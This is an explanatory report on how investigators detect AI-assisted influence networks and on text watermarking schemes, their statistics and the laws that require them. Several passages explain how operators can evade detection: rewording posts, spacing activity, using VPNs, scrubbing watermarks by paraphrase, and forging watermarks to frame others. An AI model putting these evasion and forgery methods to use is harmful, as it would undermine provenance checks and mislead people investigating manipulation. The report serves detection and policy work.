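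| X's Chinese bot farm, 2026 | Not published | Overlap with OpenAI's June report |

Only one of these eight investigations began with a published refusal. But Linvill's group took part in four of the eight, so the table partly reflects what that group looks for.

Investigators can expose a network whose text contains no trace of AI, as they did with Iranian accounts posing as Scots, Irish and Latinas. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) link at least 62 accounts to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to The Jerusalem Post, they saw no sign that a language model had written the posts. The accounts posing as Latinas all used X's website and posted at nearly identical times. Within a day of war breaking out with Israel and the United States in late February, accounts in the network, including some that had been campaigning for Scottish independence, switched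 to Iranian war propaganda.

X's own data showed that five of the accounts had connected through its "Iran Android App". *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an account posing as British that copied another account's post and mistakenly typed a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag.

### An American network with one known leak

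*PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, which sells software for detecting online manipulation, describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, and a language model worded each reply differently. Identical posts are easy to match, but these replies shared only a sentiment and a few recurring adjectives, such as "honest" and "transparent" in replies about the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. Alethea says that the varied wording made the whole network harder to detect, and that its software relied mainly on account details and posting behaviour.

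Most of the accounts were created in batches on a few days. They used stolen profile pictures, sometimes the same one twice, and posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Hashtags such as #Trump2021 suggested that nobody was checking the output.

Alethea also found at least one leaked error message, an apology "for any confusion". When its researchers tried several models, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same message word for word, though not every time. They then asked Gemini where the message came from, and the answer was Google. This is weak evidence, because models' answers to such questions are often wrong.

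The network averaged 390 posts a day over 90 days, or about 35,000 in total. If this was the only leak, the rate was about one in 35,000, compared with about one in 130 for the tweets that researchers collected from fox8. Alethea doesn't say how thoroughly it searched for leaks, so the true rate may be higher. Even so, an investigator who relied on refusals would have found very little.

The research group Antibot4Navalny later studied more than 1,360 accounts, which Alethea describes as the same network. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that about 80% of them were created in September and October 2024, just before the presidential election. A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, and the accounts always left at least ten seconds between posts. If the speed is measured from one post to the next, a 35-word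 reply posted ten seconds after the previous one is equivalent to 210 words a minute.

A person couldn't type that fast but could paste in prepared text, so the speed alone doesn't prove that the accounts ran without people. Antibot4Navalny suspected some human oversight.

The operator could easily have disguised the speed of the replies. Alethea's 400 accounts averaged only about one post a day each, so the operator could have spaced the replies minutes or hours apart without posting any less. The creation dates were a more lasting clue because an operator can't change them. To remove that clue, an operator has to replace the accounts, for example by buying or hijacking older ones, as the operators of the hijacked Australian accounts did.

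### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes the statement at length, and Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) helps to establish its date. X had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Some claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and others shared AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich.

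X didn't say how it had found the farm, why it thought the accounts were Chinese, or what the other 199,800 had been doing. Only one account in 1,000 had posted about data centres, so the size of the farm is almost no guide to the size of that campaign.

Linvill tried to check X's claim independently. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts, none of which had received any engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

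If the suspensions followed that quickly, X had caught these accounts months before OpenAI described the data-centre campaign in June. Some of the posts X displayed had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill thinks the two cases are clearly connected. X could therefore have found the accounts without knowing which model wrote their posts, perhaps from login or device data, though X has not confirmed this.

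X has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, because its owner, Elon Musk, has other companies that depend on data centres. Linvill's check reduces the worry that X invented the campaign, but also suggests that the campaign had no effect on public opinion.

### Why coordination is harder to hide than wording

Operators can reword posts without giving up anything they want, but when accounts exist to support each other, hiding their coordination means losing some of that support.

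Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an influence-for-hire operation in Israel. Clusters of automated accounts made the operation's main accounts look popular by posting AI-written comments that fitted each post, a method the operators called "Mother-Child". The comments could all be different, but they had to appear on posts from the same main accounts.

A simple model shows what it costs to hide this kind of support. Suppose an operator has N accounts and picks k of them at random to share each of P posts. Any two accounts will then have about this many shared posts in common:

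P × (k / N)²

If 20 of 100 accounts share each of 50 posts, every account shares about ten posts, and any two accounts have about two in common. Two unrelated people who each share ten posts chosen at random from 100,000 would have 0.001 in common on average. Real people overlap more because many of them share the same popular posts, so a match on an obscure post is better evidence of coordination.

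The formula does not include wording, so rewriting every caption would not change the overlap. Waiting several hours between shares would defeat a test for near-simultaneous posting, but not a test that compares a month of activity. The operator would need 1,000 accounts instead of 100 to reduce the overlap from two posts to 0.02 without losing any shares. Those accounts cost money, and each one creates more registration records for the platform to compare.

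AI can also create new links between accounts. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), a report from the network-analysis company Graphika, describes more than 300 accounts and other assets that posted videos and audio with recurring AI-generated personas or deepfakes of public figures. A face that appears on several channels can connect them even if every script is new. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* describes an older kind of link, the shared hashtags that 103 X accounts used when posting AI-generated cartoons of candidates in a Tibetan exile election.

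The argument is weaker for accounts that never support each other. The pro-Trump reply network found its audience among the people it replied to, so its accounts did not need to share the same posts or follow one another. Investigators connected them through creation dates, pictures and habits, which a more careful operator could have varied.

Small networks also give investigators less to compare. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, from ISD, a London research institute, examined four X accounts that claimed to belong to people in Belfast. All four were created on 16 August 2024, and together they had published 5,405 posts by early February 2026, about two and a half per account per day. The shared date was a striking coincidence even among only four accounts, but the operator could have avoided it with almost no effort by creating them a few weeks apart.

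The International Burke Institute had only 24 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta learned of it from OpenAI. A network that small may not produce enough joint activity to stand out on a platform, and it may not need much to find an audience. Another network that Meta removed, this one from Iran, had 35 accounts, but about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram profiles.

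Meta says that every network in the coordinated-behaviour section of its August report used generative AI, and that it identified them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. It concludes that these methods still work, but this applies only to the networks it knows about, and the lead in the Burke case came from OpenAI, which had access to ChatGPT's records. Of the nine operations Meta lists as separate case studies, it found three through its own investigations and one through OpenAI's tip. It doesn't say how it found the other five.

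### Are operators posting less?

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* offers the broadest evidence that operators are changing how accounts behave. The covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts it studied on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Both groups also posted more slowly, and the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for the pro-Russian accounts and doubled for the pro-Chinese ones.

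The company sells this kind of analysis and provides the full report only on request. Its machine-learning models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts they identified was probably a mistake. The fall in volume may also have causes other than caution. If X became better at suspending the busiest accounts, the average would drop even if operators changed nothing.

The study also excludes accounts that don't persist over time, which would include any that X suspends after two or three posts. It counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, far fewer than the 200,000 in X's Chinese bot farm. Some of the missing volume could have moved to disposable accounts.

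Other investigators only partly support Two Six Technologies' finding. Meta reports that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, split from one high-volume operation into several smaller ones after years of removals. But Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which reviews well-known operations including Doppelganger and CopyCop, found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale, while quality stayed low. Graphika also sells its research. Its cases include websites and whole campaigns, whereas Two Six Technologies counted posts by X accounts that lasted.

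The accounts in an Iranian operation became cruder over time, the opposite of the trend in the Two Six study. The March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of 294 Instagram accounts and a few on Facebook, some with detailed personas such as a political scientist with a doctorate. After Meta removed them, the operators returned with hastily made accounts that did little except comment. Good personas take time to build, so repeated removals may push some operators towards cruder accounts that are easier to find.

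Slower posting makes some tests useless, including the one that caught the pro-Trump network typing at 200 words a minute, but it has less effect on tests of joint activity. In the model above, halving the number of posts halves the overlap between accounts, but it also halves the support they can give each other.

### How companies exchange leads

The indicators that providers and platforms exchange are useful because the recipient can search its own records for them. For example, a platform may be able to use a web address from a provider's logs to find every account that linked to the site, and can then compare those accounts' devices and IP addresses.

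Companies share leads with each other. OpenAI tipped off Meta about the Burke Institute, and Meta tipped off OpenAI about the Russian operation aimed at Africa. Meta also investigated fake activists run by the Pakistani military's public-relations wing after a tip from a company it doesn't name. Companies usually investigate a tip themselves before acting on it, since innocent people may also have shared a website listed in the tip.

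Meta also publishes indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so smaller platforms and independent researchers can use them. Operators can read these public lists too and see which accounts and websites they need to replace. Creation dates and shared habits are harder to pass on this way, because a recipient needs comparable data about its own accounts to use them.

By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's arrangements for tracking influence networks, according to a Washington Post report that DiResta cites in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta used to study such networks, found that dozens of accounts Meta had identified were still active on X. DiResta also finds it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report on the data-centre campaign and X's announcement.

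### What outsiders can still check

Before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company regularly gave researchers the posts from accounts it had removed. The last such release that DiResta describes came the day before the sale and covered six networks from China and Iran that had targeted the American midterm elections. Researchers could see that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. They could also examine Twitter's reasons for blaming a country, which their own evidence sometimes didn't support.

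Data released by platforms remains useful for years. *Visual Identities in Troll Farms* (Bastos, 2025) used Twitter's releases to show that fake accounts' profile images, such as selfies and nationalist symbols, help predict whether an account belongs to an influence operation.

X made no comparable release alongside its August 2026 announcement, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 200,000 accounts belonged to one operator, or how many honest users X suspended by mistake. Meta still gives vetted researchers access to material from networks it has removed. Google publishes a regular bulletin, but the January entries in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) mostly give the number of YouTube channels and what they posted about, which is too little to check how Google linked the channels.

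The end of free access to Twitter's data in 2023 also made networks harder to find. To compare thousands of accounts, a researcher needs their posts, dates and connections in bulk. Citizen Lab's study of the accounts aimed at Iran depended on Clemson's access to X data through an authorised outside company. Once X suspends an account, researchers can study only what someone has already saved.

X now shows where an account appears to be based and which regional version of the app it uses. The Insider used this feature in reporting on accounts run from Southeast Asia that posed as Trump supporters. In the largest group, based in Vietnam, almost all the accounts claimed to be in Boston, and many shared a birth year or an exact date of birth. But operators can learn to control what the feature shows. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* warns that a VPN can distort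 both the location and the app data. One of the accounts posing as Trump supporters appeared to be in the United States until it posted in Chinese.

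## Watermarks in text: statistics, tests and law

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider deliberately builds into a model's word choices, and anyone who holds the secret key can test a text for it. Leaked refusals and telltale phrases get into posts by accident, and an operator who learns of them can filter them out, but a watermark has no phrase or special character to search for. In 2026, EU law made such marking mandatory for providers.

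### How a green-list watermark works

The best-known scheme comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who published it in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark changes this procedure:

1. A program combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list.
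2. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, so the model draws green tokens more often.
3. Once the model has drawn a token, the program makes a new split for the next one.

A simpler version bans red tokens altogether. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that a ban can spoil the text where the model has little choice. After "United States of", for example, the model would have to avoid "America" whenever that word was red. With a moderate δ, the model still chooses "America" because that word scores far above the rest. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that a high δ makes the watermark more robust but the writing worse.

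To test a text, an investigator needs the key but not the prompt. The investigator recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. People who have never seen the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If g of the T tokens are green, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count when only chance is at work, so z measures how surprising the surplus is.

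### One post or twenty-five

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 70%. A 40-token post then has 28 green tokens instead of the 20 expected by chance, which gives a z of 8/√10, or about 2.5. Under the normal approximation, about 0.57% of human posts would score at least that high, which is some 5,700 false alarms per million. The approximation is rough for so few tokens, and the exact binomial calculation gives about 8,300.

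The investigator could keep false alarms below one in a million with a stricter threshold of at least 35 green tokens out of 40, but the test would then miss more than 99% of the watermarked posts.

Pooling posts works much better. Twenty-five such posts contain 1,000 tokens, of which 700 are green, so z rises to 200/√250, or about 12.6, a score that would practically never occur by chance. With these values z equals 0.4 × √T, so 25 times as much text makes the score five times as high.

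The pooled score assumes that the same watermarked model wrote all the posts and that the posts are independent. If the model wrote only five of the 25 and a person wrote the rest, z falls back to 2.5. If a person writes a slogan that happens to have 28 green tokens out of 40, and 25 accounts copy it word for word, the pooled z is again 12.6, although no model wrote anything. The tester should therefore count repeated passages only once.

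The investigator must also choose the posts before testing them. Among 3,000 human posts, about 25 would reach 28 green tokens by luck, and pooling just those 25 would produce a score of at least 12.6.

Everyone who uses the model gets the same watermark, so detecting it in posts pooled from several accounts does not show that the accounts are connected. As with a shared writing style, showing that requires other evidence.

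### Google's SynthID-Text

In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a different scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. It changes how the software draws the next token but not the model's scores. The software first draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each one a random-looking number. The candidates go through a knockout tournament in which the higher number tends to win. Likely words enter the tournament more often, so the text still reads normally. A tester with the key checks whether the chosen words have unusually high numbers.

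According to Nature Asia, the method has one mode that sacrifices some text quality for a stronger watermark and another that preserves quality. Google tested the second on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Google watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The live test measured quality, so it doesn't show how well the watermark works on social media posts.

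Google uses SynthID in Gemini's production systems (InfoQ, 2026) and has released the code so that other developers can add the watermark to their own models. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID in Claude models released after 2 August 2026, and applies it worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The watermark covers the API and partner cloud services as well as the chat website, so it would mark text generated through a script as well as tweets that someone copies from the website by hand.

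The watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. It is sparser in factual passages, where there may be only one right word, and harder to detect in short ones. A partisan comment leaves the model more choice of words than a list of dates does, but it is usually short.

Honest users will leave the same watermark. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an immigrant who has Claude translate a post into English publishes fully watermarked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports a warning that text may test positive even if Claude only proofread it. Anthropic later explained, however, that a few corrections may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

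### OpenAI's reversal

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a text watermark in 2022. His method also changes only the source of randomness, but the key fully determines each choice. By August 2024, OpenAI had a watermark that had been ready for nearly a year but had decided not to release it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

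OpenAI had commercial and ethical reasons not to watermark ChatGPT's text. Willison (2024) cites a survey in which 69% of ChatGPT users expected detection technology to lead to false accusations of cheating, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* reports that OpenAI also worried that bad actors would get around the watermark and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. Willison added that anyone determined to cheat could use another company's model. Influence operators had already begun using other companies' models.

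On 5 October 2026, OpenAI changed course and announced a watermark in response to the EU's AI Act, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark, called textGrain, was due to reach eligible ChatGPT users in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere in the world can switch it on, but it is off by default. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

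Most operators OpenAI has exposed would therefore have escaped the watermark. An operator using the API has no reason to switch it on, and one using a VPN can appear to be outside the EU.

OpenAI's own tests also show that watermarks are harder to detect in short posts. With a target of one false alarm per 100 human texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

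OpenAI gives no detection rate for 40-token posts. If the signal grows with the square root of length, as in the green-list test, the two published rates imply that the detector would catch about one such post in six. It would also wrongly flag 10,000 human posts in every million. By the same rule, it would catch nearly every account with 25 unedited watermarked posts, even at a much stricter threshold.

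*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also found that watermarks were detectable in only about a quarter of one model's responses, which were typically around 100 tokens long, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Who can run the test

The person who finds a suspicious account usually doesn't have the watermark key. Anthropic promised a detection API in August 2026, and OpenAI keeps its detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. On 2 December, Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) that the public still lacked effective detection tools for text. Aaronson told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by this gap.

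Without the key, outsiders struggle even to confirm that a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) describes trying this on Claude in September with a published test, in which a model copies a sentence containing a run of digits and then chooses one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend consistently on the digits. He tried ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1 and found no sign of a watermark, although Anthropic says that model has one.

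A redesigned test changed only the last digit of a 40-digit number. Fable's preference for a word then varied by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on particular digits, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. In November, Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, and one of them then developed a shift of the same size without any refusals. That supports the watermark explanation, although an unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift that large.

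Even with public detectors, investigators would have to know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that all serve the same open-weight model and mark its output with their own keys. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to check it with 100 separate systems. Each extra test also adds false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 1% of human texts, at least one of 100 independent tests would flag a given human text about 63% of the time.

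*Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet* (Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes interactive watermarks, which would let testers do without the provider's key. A tester can often control part of the text a bot's model receives, for example by replying to one of its posts, and the watermarks exploit this control. Like a demand for a poem, the method could work only on a bot that reads its replies.

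### Can an operator always remove a watermark?

Rewriting weakens every text watermark in use, and providers admit it. Theorists disagree about whether a better design could solve the problem.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that reliable detection becomes impossible as machine text approaches human text. Their result applies to any detector, including a watermark test on rewritten text. Let d be the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which runs from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. They proved that

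AUC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

At a distance of 0.2, for instance, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to one sample at a time. If any difference remains, enough independent samples will reveal it. In the green-list test, for example, if rewriting reduces the share of green tokens from 70% to 52%, a single 40-token post has an average z of only 0.25, which is too low to be useful. Across 250 such posts, or 10,000 tokens, z averages 4, which would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000.

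Zhang and colleagues made a stronger claim against watermarks, also in 2023. They proved that an attacker without the key can remove any watermark while keeping the text good, provided the attacker can judge whether a text is still good and can vary it without usually making it worse. If such an attack brings the share of green tokens fully back to 50%, pooling a million posts will not help detect the watermark.

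The two results are compatible, because Chakraborty and colleagues assume that some difference survives and Zhang and colleagues describe conditions under which it doesn't. In practice, an influence operation has to decide whether removing a watermark is worth the effort. An operator with an unmarked model good enough to rewrite every post could usually have it write the posts in the first place. Watermarks are therefore most likely to catch operators who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them, much as leaked refusals did.

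The watermarking scheme affects how much editing a pooled test can tolerate. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) compares textGrain with Aaronson's method and others. Aaronson's method tends to give identical answers to identical prompts. textGrain avoids this by leaving some of the word choice to ordinary chance, but this weakens the link between the key and the text.

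The analysis assumes a text of n tokens in which only a share n⁻ᵖ of positions still carry the watermark after editing, and the model's uncertainty about each word is about n⁻ᵠ. As n grows, a test can detect Aaronson's watermark if 2p + q is below 1, but textGrain in its basic form only if p + q is below 1/2. If q is 0.2, p must be below 0.4 for Aaronson's method and below 0.3 for textGrain. In a text of 10,000 tokens, at those limits the watermark survives at about 2.5% and 6.3% of positions, respectively. The theory describes trends in very long texts and leaves out constants, so these percentages only illustrate the difference.

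### Forged watermarks

Someone may also want a text to test positive when the provider's model didn't write it. Attackers can reverse-engineer and imitate certain watermarks, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). In its study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) therefore counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a technique's reliability.

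A forger could make a real activist look like a bot. An operator with an unmarked model could also imitate another company's watermark, which would send investigators to the wrong provider. A very high z rules out chance but not forgery.

An opponent could frame a dissident without forging a watermark, by having Claude translate the dissident's essay and passing the result off as the dissident's own English. The test would correctly find Claude's watermark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the dissident had used Claude. If the provider still has its records, it might be able to settle the matter by checking which user asked for the translation.

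Cryptographers have designed watermarks based on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Such a scheme would allow public detection without making forgery easier, but it would also let operators test their posts for the watermark before publishing them.

### What the law requires

The main legal duty comes from Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated text so that a machine can detect it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. It has applied to systems already on the market since 2 December, because the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, gave them extra time (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

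Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes this duty from Article 50(4), which requires people and organisations that use AI systems to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. An operator who relies on deception is very unlikely to comply, so any new evidence has to come from the providers.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. The final code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is more specific but voluntary. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that companies that don't sign have to justify their own measures to the authorities, and that the Commission knows of no single technique that meets the Act's standards. The Commission therefore expects providers to combine several, such as watermarks and metadata. The combination adds little for influence operations, because copying text from a file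 into a post drops the metadata.

PPC Land reports that the code exempts very short text from watermarking but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Most posts on X are much shorter. But an operator who asks for 50 tweets at once, as the Kenyan operator did, gets a reply of perhaps 2,000 tokens. If the threshold applies to the whole reply, the provider has to watermark it, and the pattern remains in the tweets when the operator posts them separately.

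Open-weight models are harder to cover. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so a company that offers a chatbot based on an open-weight model has to mark its output. But someone who runs the model privately can leave the watermark off, because schemes like SynthID-Text are part of the software that chooses the words, not part of the model itself.

Developers could instead build a watermark into the model's weights. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) tested this on two small models. Under the strongest attack tested, detection fell to 50% only when text quality had dropped to 0 out of 100. The paper's robustness guarantee assumes that the attacker can't already produce good text by other means. An operator who can download an unmarked model could use that instead of attacking the marked one.

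Chinese measures in force since September 2025 require services to add visible labels to generated text and hidden labels to file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users can ask for text without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. These records could be more useful to an investigator than the label, though only the Chinese authorities are likely to see them.

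California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The disclosure rules do not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties, beginning in January 2027, for websites that host downloadable models.

| Rules | Text | Short posts | Open-weight models |
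|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50(2) and the code | Covered | Code exempts very short text; watermark required above 200 tokens | Covered when offered as a system; private use is hard to police |
| China: labelling measures | Covered, through visible labels and metadata | No exemption for length | Covered when a company offers a public service |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Disclosure rules do not cover it | Not covered | Hosting duties from 2027, but not for text |

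### Has a watermark exposed an influence operation?

No published takedown by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or X appears to have relied on a text watermark. Timing partly explains this. Anthropic published its nine influence cases in September 2026, only weeks after it began watermarking new models, and OpenAI announced textGrain in October.

A provider also needs a watermark less than anyone else does. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI matched six tweets to a ChatGPT reply in its own records. A watermark would have shown only that an OpenAI model had probably written the tweets. A watermark could still help a provider that has deleted the conversation, or one that wants to check a suspicious account without reading users' chats.

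The first such case may come sooner with images than with text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company would add SynthID to the images its tools generate and let the public check for it. Unlike metadata, the watermark can survive a screenshot. Both Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report used AI-generated cartoons, and anyone who finds a similar cartoon made since May can upload it to OpenAI's tool. A negative result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed the watermark or used another company's model.

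Platforms have the most to gain from text watermarks. They can pool hundreds of posts from one account and limit the test to accounts that already share links or login data, which keeps false alarms down. But they would need access to each provider's detector, and no provider has announced such an arrangement for text. Access would let a platform learn which company's model wrote an account's posts, and so which company to ask for the prompts.
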